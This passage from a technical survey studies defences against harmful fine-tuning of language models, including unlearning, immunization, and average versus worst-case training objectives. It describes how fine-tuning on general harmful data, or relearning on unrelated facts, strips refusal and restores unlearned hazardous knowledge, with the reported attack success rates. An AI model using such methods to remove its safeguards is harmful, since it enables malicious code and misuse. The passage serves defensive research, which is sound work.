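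A model's weights can move in as many independent directions as there are parameters, and a dataset determines which of these directions fine-tuning takes. Write $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ for the loss on a harmful dataset $D$ and $g_D$ for its gradient, the list of slopes of this loss with respect to each parameter. One step of training on $D$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_D$. For a small step, the loss on another dataset $D'$ becomes

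$$\mathcal{L}_{D'}(\theta - \eta g_D) \approx \mathcal{L}_{D'}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{D'} \cdot g_D.$$

Training on $D$ therefore helps with $D'$ to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. If the gradients are at right angles, their inner product is zero and the step has almost no effect on $D'$.

The same geometry limits defences. If the defender flattens the loss along the gradients of $D$, the first steps of an attack with $D$ achieve little. But an attacker with $D'$ moves along $g_{D'}$, and if that direction is nearly at right angles to the gradients of $D$, the defence may not have changed the slope along it. With one gradient per example, 1,000 examples span at most 1,000 directions at any given setting of the weights, out of eight billion in a model like Llama-3-8B. Methods that raise the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss)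 have the same limit, because they compute it on the defender's data.

The experiment with invented authors supports the first part of this argument. The similarly worded questions were the ones that brought the names back, and in the unlearned model their gradients were closely aligned with those of the unlearned questions.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a similar pattern in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They found the directions along which the activations vary most on the text to be forgotten, and a few of these accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these dominant directions and left the others nearly untouched. Relearning, which is fine-tuning that brings unlearned knowledge back, then often reversed more than 90 percent of the change in the dominant directions and much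 less in the rest. From a simplified model of training, the researchers derived the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attack reverses:

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\, \sigma_k^2\, T_r).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the direction, $T_r$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with one hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover by the same fraction. The formula assumes that the attacker's data have the same dominant directions as the unlearned text.

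These measurements show that the effect of one dataset can be narrow. The attack here reversed the defence's changes instead of avoiding them, so the measurements do not show that an attacker with data from outside that dataset can succeed along a direction the defence left unchanged. The mathematical argument that such directions exist is simple, but there is less direct evidence for it than for the effect of wording.

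### Harms share a refusal mechanism

Refusal seems to be a fairly simple mechanism inside a chat model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a model's activations largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the refusal directions for different categories of harm resemble one another. The models represent whether a request is harmful along a separate direction, which varies more between categories. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed this representation of harmfulness.

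Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to break the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with 97 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in a set of cybersecurity tasks, yet a simple classifier reading their later layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Because the researchers trained a new classifier for each model, this result shows that the information is still there, but not that the model still uses it as it did before.

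If many harms depend on the same link, an attacker can break it with data about any of them. Tian and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model. They fine-tuned it separately on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, with the same settings. CyberStrike and a part of CySecBench contained malicious coding tasks, while LLM-LAT contained general harmful instructions with compliant answers. The researchers then gave each fine-tuned model requests for harmful code from three benchmarks, and a language model graded the answers. An attack counted as successful if the answer engaged with the harmful request and did not just discuss the subject in general terms.

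All three datasets made the model less likely to refuse requests for harmful code, and the general dataset had the largest effect on every benchmark. After the model was trained on it, the attack succeeded on 98.48 percent of the tasks in the cybersecurity part of HarmBench, 91.63 percent in MalwareBench and 97.19 percent in RMCBench. Before any fine-tuning, the model had complied with about 10 percent of a sample of 30 HarmBench requests.

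A defender who immunizes a coding model with examples of malicious code would therefore have prepared for the less damaging kind of data. But the experiment covers only one model, and the datasets differ in more than their subject. The answers in the general dataset may be more compliant, and that dataset may include some requests about malware. Tian and colleagues show that an attacker can obtain harmful code without using data about it, but not that general data are always more effective.

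Fine-tuning data that look benign can weaken safety as well, as experiments in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) confirmed for a recent Llama model.

### Unlearned knowledge can return with other facts

A capability safeguard does not depend on refusal, but training on unrelated facts can bring unlearned knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test for whether a method has removed facts or only hidden them. They took facts that cannot be inferred from one another, split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, and made the model unlearn both. Then they fine-tuned it on $T$ and tested it on $V$. If the facts in $V$ had been removed from the weights, training on $T$ could not restore them.

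The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts the model had learned in its original training. One paired twentieth-century events with their years, another contained WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed, and the third drew $T$ and $V$ from different subject areas of MMLU. $T$ contained 628 questions and $V$ contained 157. The three unlearning methods lowered the model's accuracy on these questions and reduced its accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent.

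Deeb and Roger measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

It was at least 88 percent for every method on these three collections. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. With one method, training on $T$ still restored the years even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on unrelated material to 25 percent. The attack also succeeded against a model treated with RepNoise, after a wide search over learning rates.

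A fourth collection, of randomly generated names and birthdays, served as a control. A model that had never seen the birthdays in $V$ reached at most 31.2 percent on them after training on $T$, so $T$ contained little information about them. The model first had to learn these birthdays through fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods were much more robust here, with recovery rates below 35 percent. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to remove. Experiments with invented facts, including the one with the 200 authors, may therefore overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from the original training.

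The test can also miss facts that are still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on $T$ might not reveal $V$. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence that the method removed the facts than a high rate is that it hid them.

Newer methods do better on the same test, which Xiao and colleagues ran with Llama-3.1-8B. Before unlearning, the model answered 57.6 percent of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU, one of the methods Deeb and Roger had tested, lowered this to 28.7 percent, but the attack raised it to 54.6. The best new combination lowered it to 25.9 percent with hardly any loss of general knowledge, and the attack raised it to only 31.6. On the biosecurity questions, the attack raised this combination's score from 22.8 to 26.4 percent, which is close to chance.

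This combination avoids the dominant directions that relearning easily reverses by removing them from the activations before computing the unlearning loss and from each weight update. To check whether the choice of directions mattered, the researchers removed 32 random directions from the activations instead. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack was then 37.6 percent rather than 31.6 percent. So unlearned knowledge does not inevitably return, at least when the attacker trains for a limited time on data like the defender's.

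A model can also appear to relearn unlearned material because the attack has partly restored its general ability. In one case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had damaged a model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was only 26 percent. Relearning raised that accuracy to 55 percent and raised the model's score on the unlearned questions by 17 percentage points. The higher score on the unlearned questions was probably a side effect of the partial repair. Of the 16 models with a clear recovery, this was the only one that had collapsed in this way, but a study of relearning still has to track general ability.

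### Whether a shared mechanism could also help the defender

The overlap between harms that lets one attack work against many of them might also let one defence protect against many. If refusals of malware, fraud and weapons requests all use the same mechanism, a defender who made it hard to train away would not need data on every harm. Some evidence suggests that protective changes carry over. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers edited a small part of a model's weights to make it refuse one category of harm, and the effect spread to neighbouring categories. However, they measured this on harmful prompts, and a stronger tendency to refuse may be just as easy to train away as the original one.

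Refusal is also not entirely shared across categories of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes category-specific signals that remain after the general harmfulness signal is subtracted. In the three models it studied, these signals could trigger refusal on their own. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that disabling the internal features that drive refusal had different effects across categories. Refusal also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal responded to harm in two, to moral content more broadly in a third, and to something unclear in the fourth. A defence of the shared part of refusal could therefore leave some harms uncovered, and which ones may depend on the model.

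In unlearning, the training itself may create the shared mechanism. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the unlearned facts. Training on any of these facts would then remove the inhibitor and bring back the rest, which would explain Deeb and Roger's result.

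To test the idea, Qian and colleagues tried to create several inhibitors through layered unlearning. They made a model unlearn set $A$ while training it on set $B$, which forces the suppression to be specific to $A$, and then made it unlearn both. In a toy classification task, retraining on $B$ raised accuracy on $A$ from 2 to 93 percent after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30 percent after layered unlearning.

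With the language model Zephyr-7B and three sets, the barrier worked in only one direction. Retraining on the second set brought back the third but not the first, while retraining on the first could bring back much of the other two. Training on running text also overcame more of the added protection than training on multiple-choice questions did. How a defender trains a model can thus determine how much its safeguards share. But splitting up the suppression only limits the damage from an attack that has succeeded on one set. Protection transfers only if the shared mechanism itself withstands training.

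A defender can test whether a defence has hardened a mechanism that all the harms share, or has only fitted its dataset, by varying the harm and the source of the data separately. One attack uses a new harm in the defender's own format and style, and the other uses the old harm in new words from a new source. If the defence has hardened the shared mechanism, both attacks should fail. If it has only fitted its dataset, it may stop the first attack, but the second should succeed and also remove refusal for other harms.

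RepNoise has been tested against rough versions of both attacks. It resisted new harms from BeaverTails but failed on HEx-PHI. This suggests that its protection is tied to the dataset, although HEx-PHI also has a few harm categories that BeaverTails lacks. Paraphrasing the BeaverTails attack examples would be a cleaner test because the harms would stay the same. If the paraphrased examples defeated the defence, the defender could paraphrase the defence data too and check whether protection returned.

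The effect of each of these attacks also needs to be compared with its effect on an undefended model. Tian and colleagues' three datasets did different amounts of damage to the same unprotected model, so one attack can do more damage than another to a defended model even when the defence has reduced the damage from both by the same proportion.

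## Average, worst-case and distributionally robust objectives

A defender with data for several harmful tasks has to combine them into one training objective. The simplest way is to average over the tasks, but an attacker will look for the task on which the defence does worst. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have long compared average and worst-case objectives, mostly for models that must handle data that were rare or absent in training, and only some of their findings apply to immunization.

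### The defender's problem written three ways

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the task family and $\tau$ a harmful task in it. Write $U_\tau(\theta)$ for the harmful performance that an attacker reaches by fine-tuning a model with weights $\theta$ on task $\tau$. Write $B(\theta)$ for the benign usefulness that the defender gives up, which includes lost general ability and slower benign fine-tuning. The defender wants both to be low, and a number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness counts. With a single harmful task $\tau_0$, the problem is

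$$\min_\theta \; U_{\tau_0}(\theta) + \lambda B(\theta).$$

MLAC solves a problem of this kind. A defender who averages over the family needs a probability $P(\tau)$ for each task and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\big[U_\tau(\theta)\big] + \lambda B(\theta).$$

TAR also averages, but over attacks that all pursue the same harm. The worst-case objective replaces the average with a maximum:

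$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} U_\tau(\theta) + \lambda B(\theta).$$

The average error and the maximum error can favour different models. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example from ordinary prediction, where a domain is one source or kind of data. One model has an error rate of 30 percent in every domain. Another makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error rate of 50 percent in the other half. Training on the average selects the second model, because its average error rate is 25 percent, whereas minimising the maximum selects the first.

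In the average objective, $P$ is a guess about what attackers will do. A defender has few records of real attacks from which to estimate the probabilities in $P$, whereas a developer working on ordinary prediction can use past data. An attacker may also choose a task precisely because the defender thought it unlikely.

Taking the maximum over tasks requires no task probabilities, but the scores must be on a common scale. Suppose a defence leaves attackers with 80 percent accuracy on one harmful task and 40 percent on another. The maximum is 80 percent, even if 40 percent on the other task would be far more dangerous. The defender therefore has to decide how much harm each score represents before taking the maximum.

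### Distributionally robust optimization

The usual way to train a model is to minimize its average loss on the training data, which researchers call empirical risk minimization. It works well if later data come from the same distribution. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares for data that do not. The developer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions and trains for the worst one in it:

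$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and the supremum is the largest expected loss over distributions in the set.

The effect of DRO depends heavily on $\mathcal{Q}$, which is often chosen to contain every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data. If the distance is very small, DRO does little more than smooth ordinary training. If it is large, $\mathcal{Q}$ includes implausible distributions, such as one that consists mostly of a few mislabelled examples, and training for them makes the model worse on realistic data.

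Such an uncertainty set would not help much against a new harmful dataset. Under several common distance measures, it contains only reweighted versions of the training data, so increasing the allowed distance would not add any question the defender has never seen. To prepare for other harms, the defender has to add them to the set by hand.

### Group DRO and its reweighting step

Group DRO defines the uncertainty set through known groups in the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the training data are a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$. The uncertainty set contains every other mixture of the same groups:

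$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss. The worst mixture reaches this maximum by putting all its weight on the group with the largest loss, and the objective becomes that group's loss.

A simple algorithm would find the worst group at each step and train only on that, but training then tends to be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, and all the weights start out equal. At each step, the algorithm draws a group $g$ and an example from it, computes the loss $\ell$ and makes two updates:

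$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell.$$

Between the two, it divides each weight by the sum of all the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 1, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. If the losses did not change, ten updates for each group would move the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.73 and 0.27. In practice, the model soon improves on the group with the larger weight, and the weights shift again.

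Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. For Waterbirds, they pasted bird photographs onto backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model must recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading clue. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws every group equally often.

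| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by at most 3.5 points. It needed strong regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Without it, the networks classified almost every training example correctly in every group, so the worst group had almost no loss left to reduce. In that case, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1 percent worst-group test accuracy on CelebA. When training stopped early, group DRO reached 88.3 percent and ordinary training reached 25.0 percent.

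Immunization could have the same problem. If a model already resists every simulated attacker in training, the average and worst-case objectives are both near their best values, and switching from one to the other adds no protection against a real attacker.

Giving dangerous tasks a larger fixed weight may not be an adequate substitute for the algorithm when the model is a neural network. Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In a toy example with a non-convex loss, the robust solution had a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gave 1.0.

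Small groups need extra attention because a model overfits them more easily. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent. Harmful datasets also differ greatly in size, so a defender might need a similar correction.

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first paper to use distributionally robust optimization (DRO) against harmful fine-tuning. It applies DRO to groups of safety-training examples, not to groups of harmful tasks.

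### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst few percent of tasks, is a compromise between the average and the maximum loss. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) use it in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* to train models that must adapt quickly to new tasks. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the value at risk is the loss that a share $\alpha$ of the tasks does not exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average loss over the remaining tasks. At $\alpha = 0$ it equals the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

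Suppose a defence covers 100 equally likely harmful tasks. Attackers reach 30 percent on 90 of them, 50 percent on nine and 80 percent on one. The average is 32.3 percent and the maximum is 80 percent. The conditional value at risk at $\alpha = 0.9$ is the average over the ten worst tasks, which is 53 percent.

Computing it does not require sorting all the tasks. With $\ell_\tau(\theta)$ as the loss after adaptation to task $\tau$,

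$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\xi} \Big\{ \xi + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\max(\ell_\tau(\theta) - \xi,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best threshold $\xi$ is the value at risk, and only tasks with losses above it contribute to the expectation. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat two stages throughout training. They draw a batch of tasks and estimate $\xi$ from their losses, then update the model using only the tasks with losses above the estimate.

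Wang and colleagues prefer this milder objective to a pure worst-case one, which may prepare the model for a case that almost never occurs. That reason is weaker for a defender, since an attacker who finds the rare bad case will use it every time. But the milder objective is also useful when no defence can block one of the tasks. The maximum then stays at that task's value whatever the defender does about the others, while an average over the worst ten percent still falls when the defence improves on the other nine tasks in that group.

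*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related objective, which minimizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss across domains. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the trained model's loss should stay below that quantile on about nine out of ten new domains. This requires new domains to arise at random in the same way as the old ones, so it would not hold for tasks that an attacker picks.

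### Task-Robust MAML

Sagawa and colleagues measure the loss of a finished model, whereas immunization concerns the loss after someone has trained the model further. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a standard meta-learning method, minimizes the average loss after a few training steps on each task. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) apply the worst-case idea to MAML by minimizing the maximum of these losses across tasks instead.

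Their tasks consist of many small learning problems, which they call instances. Instance $j$ of task $i$ has a few training examples and a few test examples. The model takes one gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the training examples, and its loss on the test examples then counts. Averaging over the $m_i$ instances of the task gives

$$\hat{F}_i(w) = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \hat{f}_{ij}\big(w - \gamma \nabla \hat{f}_{ij}(w; D^{\text{train}}_{ij});\; D^{\text{test}}_{ij}\big),$$

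where $w$ are the starting weights and $\hat{f}_{ij}(w; D)$ is the average loss on the examples in $D$. With $n$ tasks, the objective is

$$\min_w \max_{1 \le i \le n} \hat{F}_i(w) \;=\; \min_w \max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^n p_i \hat{F}_i(w),$$

where the $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. As in group DRO, the worst mixture puts all its weight on one task.

In each round, the algorithm draws a few tasks and one instance of each, takes the inner gradient step and measures the test losses. It then changes $w$ to lower the losses, weighted by $p$, and raises each $p_i$ in proportion to the loss of its task. It then moves $p$ to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. When there are few tasks, this takes about as much computation as ordinary MAML.

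If every $\hat{F}_i$ is convex, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient computations, the best possible rate for such problems. For neural networks, which are not convex, Collins and colleagues prove only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient with respect to $w$ has length at most $\epsilon$ and the task weights are within $\delta$ of the worst mixture. This point need not be close to the best solution, and reaching it takes on the order of $\max(1/\epsilon^5, 1/\delta^5)$ gradient computations. Halving both errors therefore multiplies the number of computations by about 32, compared with 4 in the convex case.

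They also bound the loss on a new task. Suppose the new task is a mixture of the observed ones in which task $i$ has share $a_i$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \rho$, the solution $w^*$ satisfies

$$F_{\text{new}}(w^*) \le \max_i \hat{F}_i(w^*) + \sum_{i=1}^n a_i \left( 2 \mathfrak{R}_i + c \sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\rho)}{2 m_i}} \right).$$

The first term is the worst loss on the observed tasks. The rest accounts for having seen only $m_i$ instances of each task. Here $c$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_i$ measures how easily a model of this kind could fit random noise. $\mathfrak{R}_i$ generally shrinks as $m_i$ grows.

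The guarantee covers any mixture of the observed tasks, but no task outside them. In an equal mixture of malware and fraud, half of the instances are malware problems and half are fraud problems, and the model trains on each instance separately. The guarantee does not apply to an attacker who combines malware and fraud examples in a single training set, because the result of that training need not lie between the results of the two separate attacks.

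In the experiments, the robust version also helped with some tasks that the bound does not cover. In one experiment, a small network had to predict a sine wave from five points. Most training waves had amplitudes up to 1.05 and a few had amplitudes just under 5, while the test waves covered the whole range. Minimizing the maximum lowered the worst squared error over the test tasks from 3.89 to 2.82 and raised the average only from 1.02 to 1.09. The theorem does not explain this result, because a wave of amplitude 3 is not a mixture of small and large waves.

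In another experiment, the network learned to distinguish 20 handwritten characters from one example of each. Each task was a different alphabet, with 25 used for training and 20 new ones for testing. On the worst training alphabet, accuracy rose from 33.9 percent with MAML to 82.4 percent. On the new alphabets, it rose from 67.6 to 74.3 percent on average and from 49.7 to 58.4 percent on the worst one. Part of the gain may come from sampling the alphabets equally, since MAML had trained far more often on the large ones.

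### Using these methods to make adaptation fail

Collins and colleagues and Wang and colleagues designed their methods to make adaptation succeed. A defender wants it to fail, so the worst task is the one on which the attacker ends with the lowest loss. If $L_\tau$ is the loss on harmful task $\tau$, the defender's problem without the usefulness term is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \; L_\tau\big(\text{attack}_\tau(\theta)\big).$$

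Some of the theory no longer applies when the sign is reversed. A convex function is easy to minimize but generally hard to maximize, so the rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ doesn't hold even for simple models. The results also assume a bounded loss. Cross-entropy on harmful text can grow without limit, so the defender would have to use a bounded measure, such as the entropy in TAR.

If a developer has shown that a model adapts well to every observed task after one gradient step, a user who trains it longer and tunes the settings carefully will usually get a better result than promised. But an attacker who does the same may break a defence that held against a single step. A worst case over tasks is therefore only as reliable as the simulated attack on each task, and a defender who covers more harmful tasks but keeps a weak simulated attacker may gain little.

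### Ordinary training as a baseline

Domain generalization is the study of how to train a model on several domains so that it works on a new one. Its methods include group DRO and invariance methods, which look for features that relate to the answer in the same way in every training domain. A defender faces a similar problem with harmful tasks and might borrow these methods, but the methods have had mixed results.

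*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. In PACS, one of these datasets, the domains are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and the model is trained on three and tested on the fourth. Each method used the same network, the same random variations of the training images and the same number of attempts to find good settings. The researchers trained 45,900 networks in all.

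Ordinary training on the pooled data reached an average accuracy of 67.0 percent. The best of the other eight methods reached 67.2 percent, invariant risk minimization reached 66.0 percent, and group DRO reached 65.5 percent. Under each of three rules for choosing the settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections, probably because it used a larger network and more careful tuning.

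This does not contradict the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose test data contained the same groups as the training data in different proportions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on a domain that the model had never seen, and they reported average accuracy, which group DRO does not try to maximize. About three quarters of group DRO's deficit comes from one collection, DomainNet, on which it scored 33.7 percent and ordinary training scored 41.2 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that better methods may exist and that their image collections may not be the right test.

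Later results are somewhat better for the specialized methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on PACS. Ordinary training scored 83.8 percent, and several newer methods scored between 85 and 87.3. Invariant risk minimization still scored below ordinary training, at 81.1. The highest score came from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, so the architecture may account for some of the gain.

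In *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024), by contrast, ordinary training scored 86.2 percent on PACS, and the best method in the same table scored 86.7. The baseline differs by more than two points between the two studies, about as much as most of the newer methods gain. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests one reason for the methods' disappointing record. Many of them penalize differences between domains, and a model that lowers this penalty may fit its training data less well, which hurts its performance on both old and new domains.

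For immunization, the baseline is a defence that pools all the harmful tasks and trains on their average. A worst-case method should have to beat that baseline with the same data, the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning. The defender also has to choose the settings without looking at the test tasks, because tasks used for tuning are effectively no longer unseen.

### The condition-number account of immunization

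All the objectives so far include the attacker's result, so the defender has to simulate an attack on each task. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulation with a property of the loss that the defender can calculate directly. Its theory covers linear probes, a simple attack in which the attacker leaves the model's feature extractor unchanged and trains only a linear layer on top of it.

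In the theory, the feature extractor is linear too, so it just multiplies each input by a matrix $\theta$. Let the rows of $X$ be the inputs of a task and let $Y$ contain the desired outputs. The attacker looks for weights $w$ that minimize the squared error $\|X\theta w - Y\|^2$. Up to a constant factor, the curvature of this loss is the matrix

$$H = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X,$$

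where $K$ is the covariance of the task's data and shows how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The condition number $\kappa$ of $H$ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. If it is large, the loss forms a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent then has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the steep sides, and it moves slowly along the floor. With a suitable fixed step size,

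$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t \, \|w_0 - w^*\|^2,$$

where $w_t$ are the attacker's weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ are the best weights. According to this bound, 44 steps are enough to reduce the squared distance to one percent when $\kappa = 10$. When $\kappa = 1000$, the bound guarantees this only after about 4,600 steps.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions. The condition number for the harmful task must be much larger with the feature extractor than without it. For the model's original task, it must be no larger than without the extractor. And the model must still perform well on the original task. Their training objective has a term for each condition:

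$$\min_{\omega, \theta} \; \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(H_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(H_{\text{original}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}(\omega, \theta),$$

where $\omega$ is the linear layer for the original task. The term $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ penalizes a large condition number. The term $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ penalizes a small one, and it is the inverse of half the gap between the average squared singular value and the smallest squared one. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either term alone moves its condition number in the right direction. They have no such proof for all three terms together.

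The desired outputs $Y$ do not appear in $H$, so two tasks with the same inputs have the same condition number, even if one is harmless and the other harmful. The method can find a $\theta$ that makes training hard for one task and easy for another only if the two tasks' inputs vary most or least along different directions.

The first experiment used house sales data, which the researchers split by zoning category. The original task was to predict lot size, and the "harmful" task was to predict price. Immunization multiplied the condition number for price by 18.9 and the one for lot size by 0.053. Zheng and colleagues call the ratio of these two factors, about 356, the relative immunization ratio. IMMA, Zheng and Yeh's method, had a ratio of only 2.0 because it made both tasks harder.

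A method can have a high ratio but give weak protection. A simpler method that optimized the two condition numbers directly had a ratio of 92.6 but raised the condition number for the harmful task by a factor of only 1.5. Almost all of its ratio came from making the original task easier.

In a second experiment, the researchers split handwritten digit recognition into ten yes-or-no tasks, one per digit, and tested every pair of different tasks, with one as the harmful task and the other as the original. Their method worked for all 90 pairs, with an average ratio of 70. The direct method failed for 32 pairs.

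They then went beyond the theory to two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and changed only the last layers. The harmful tasks were to recognize car models and to identify the country where a photo was taken. With ResNet18, an older type of network, the condition number for the harmful task rose by a factor of 2.4 for cars and 3.3 for countries, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2 percent to 62.4 and 65.0 percent, respectively. With a vision transformer, a newer type, the factors were 7.9 and 20.9, and ImageNet accuracy rose by about one point. On the car task, a linear probe also learned more slowly than with any other method. In each case the defender had the harmful task's data, so the experiments do not test transfer.

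The condition number $\kappa$ gives only a worst-case bound on how slowly gradient descent converges, so an attacker may train much faster than the bound suggests. If the initial error lies entirely along the steepest direction, a single step of size $1/\sigma_{\max}$ removes it, however large $\kappa$ is. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore also try to make the gradient small. An attacker who changes coordinates before training may also be able to undo the distortion completely.

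### A worked example with two known tasks and one unknown task

The following example is illustrative and does not come from an experiment. It uses the linear theory with only two input directions, so that one can follow the numbers by hand. Harmful tasks A and B vary strongly in opposite directions, and the benign task varies equally in both:

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\text{benign}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

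If $\theta$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the inputs unchanged, the condition numbers are 100 for A, 100 for B and 1 for the benign task. The defender wants to raise the numbers for A and B and can accept a benign number of up to 10. This limit is looser than the rule of Zheng and colleagues, which does not allow the benign number to rise.

One option is to stretch the first axis by $\sqrt{10}$. Curvature depends on the square of the stretch, so the first entry of each matrix grows tenfold. The curvatures for A become 100 and 0.1, with a condition number of 1000. Those for B become 1 and 10, with a condition number of 10, so task B is easier to learn than before the defence.

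The defender could instead stretch the diagonal, at 45 degrees to both axes, by the same factor. For A, the two curvatures are then about 55.4 and 0.18, so the condition number is about 307, and by symmetry it is the same for B. These figures come from the singular values of $H$. Zheng and colleagues' closed formula would give 10 instead, because it is exact only when the stretch lines up with the axes along which the data vary.

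Suppose the attacker has a third task, C, that the defender did not know about. Its data have a variance of 0.1 along the stretched diagonal and 10 perpendicular to it. The table gives all the condition numbers. For harmful tasks, a higher number is better for the defender.

| Feature extractor | A | B | Benign | Mean of A and B | Worst of A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
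| First axis stretched | 1000 | 10 | 10 | 505 | 10 | 307 |
| Diagonal stretched | 307 | 307 | 10 | 307 | 307 | 10 |

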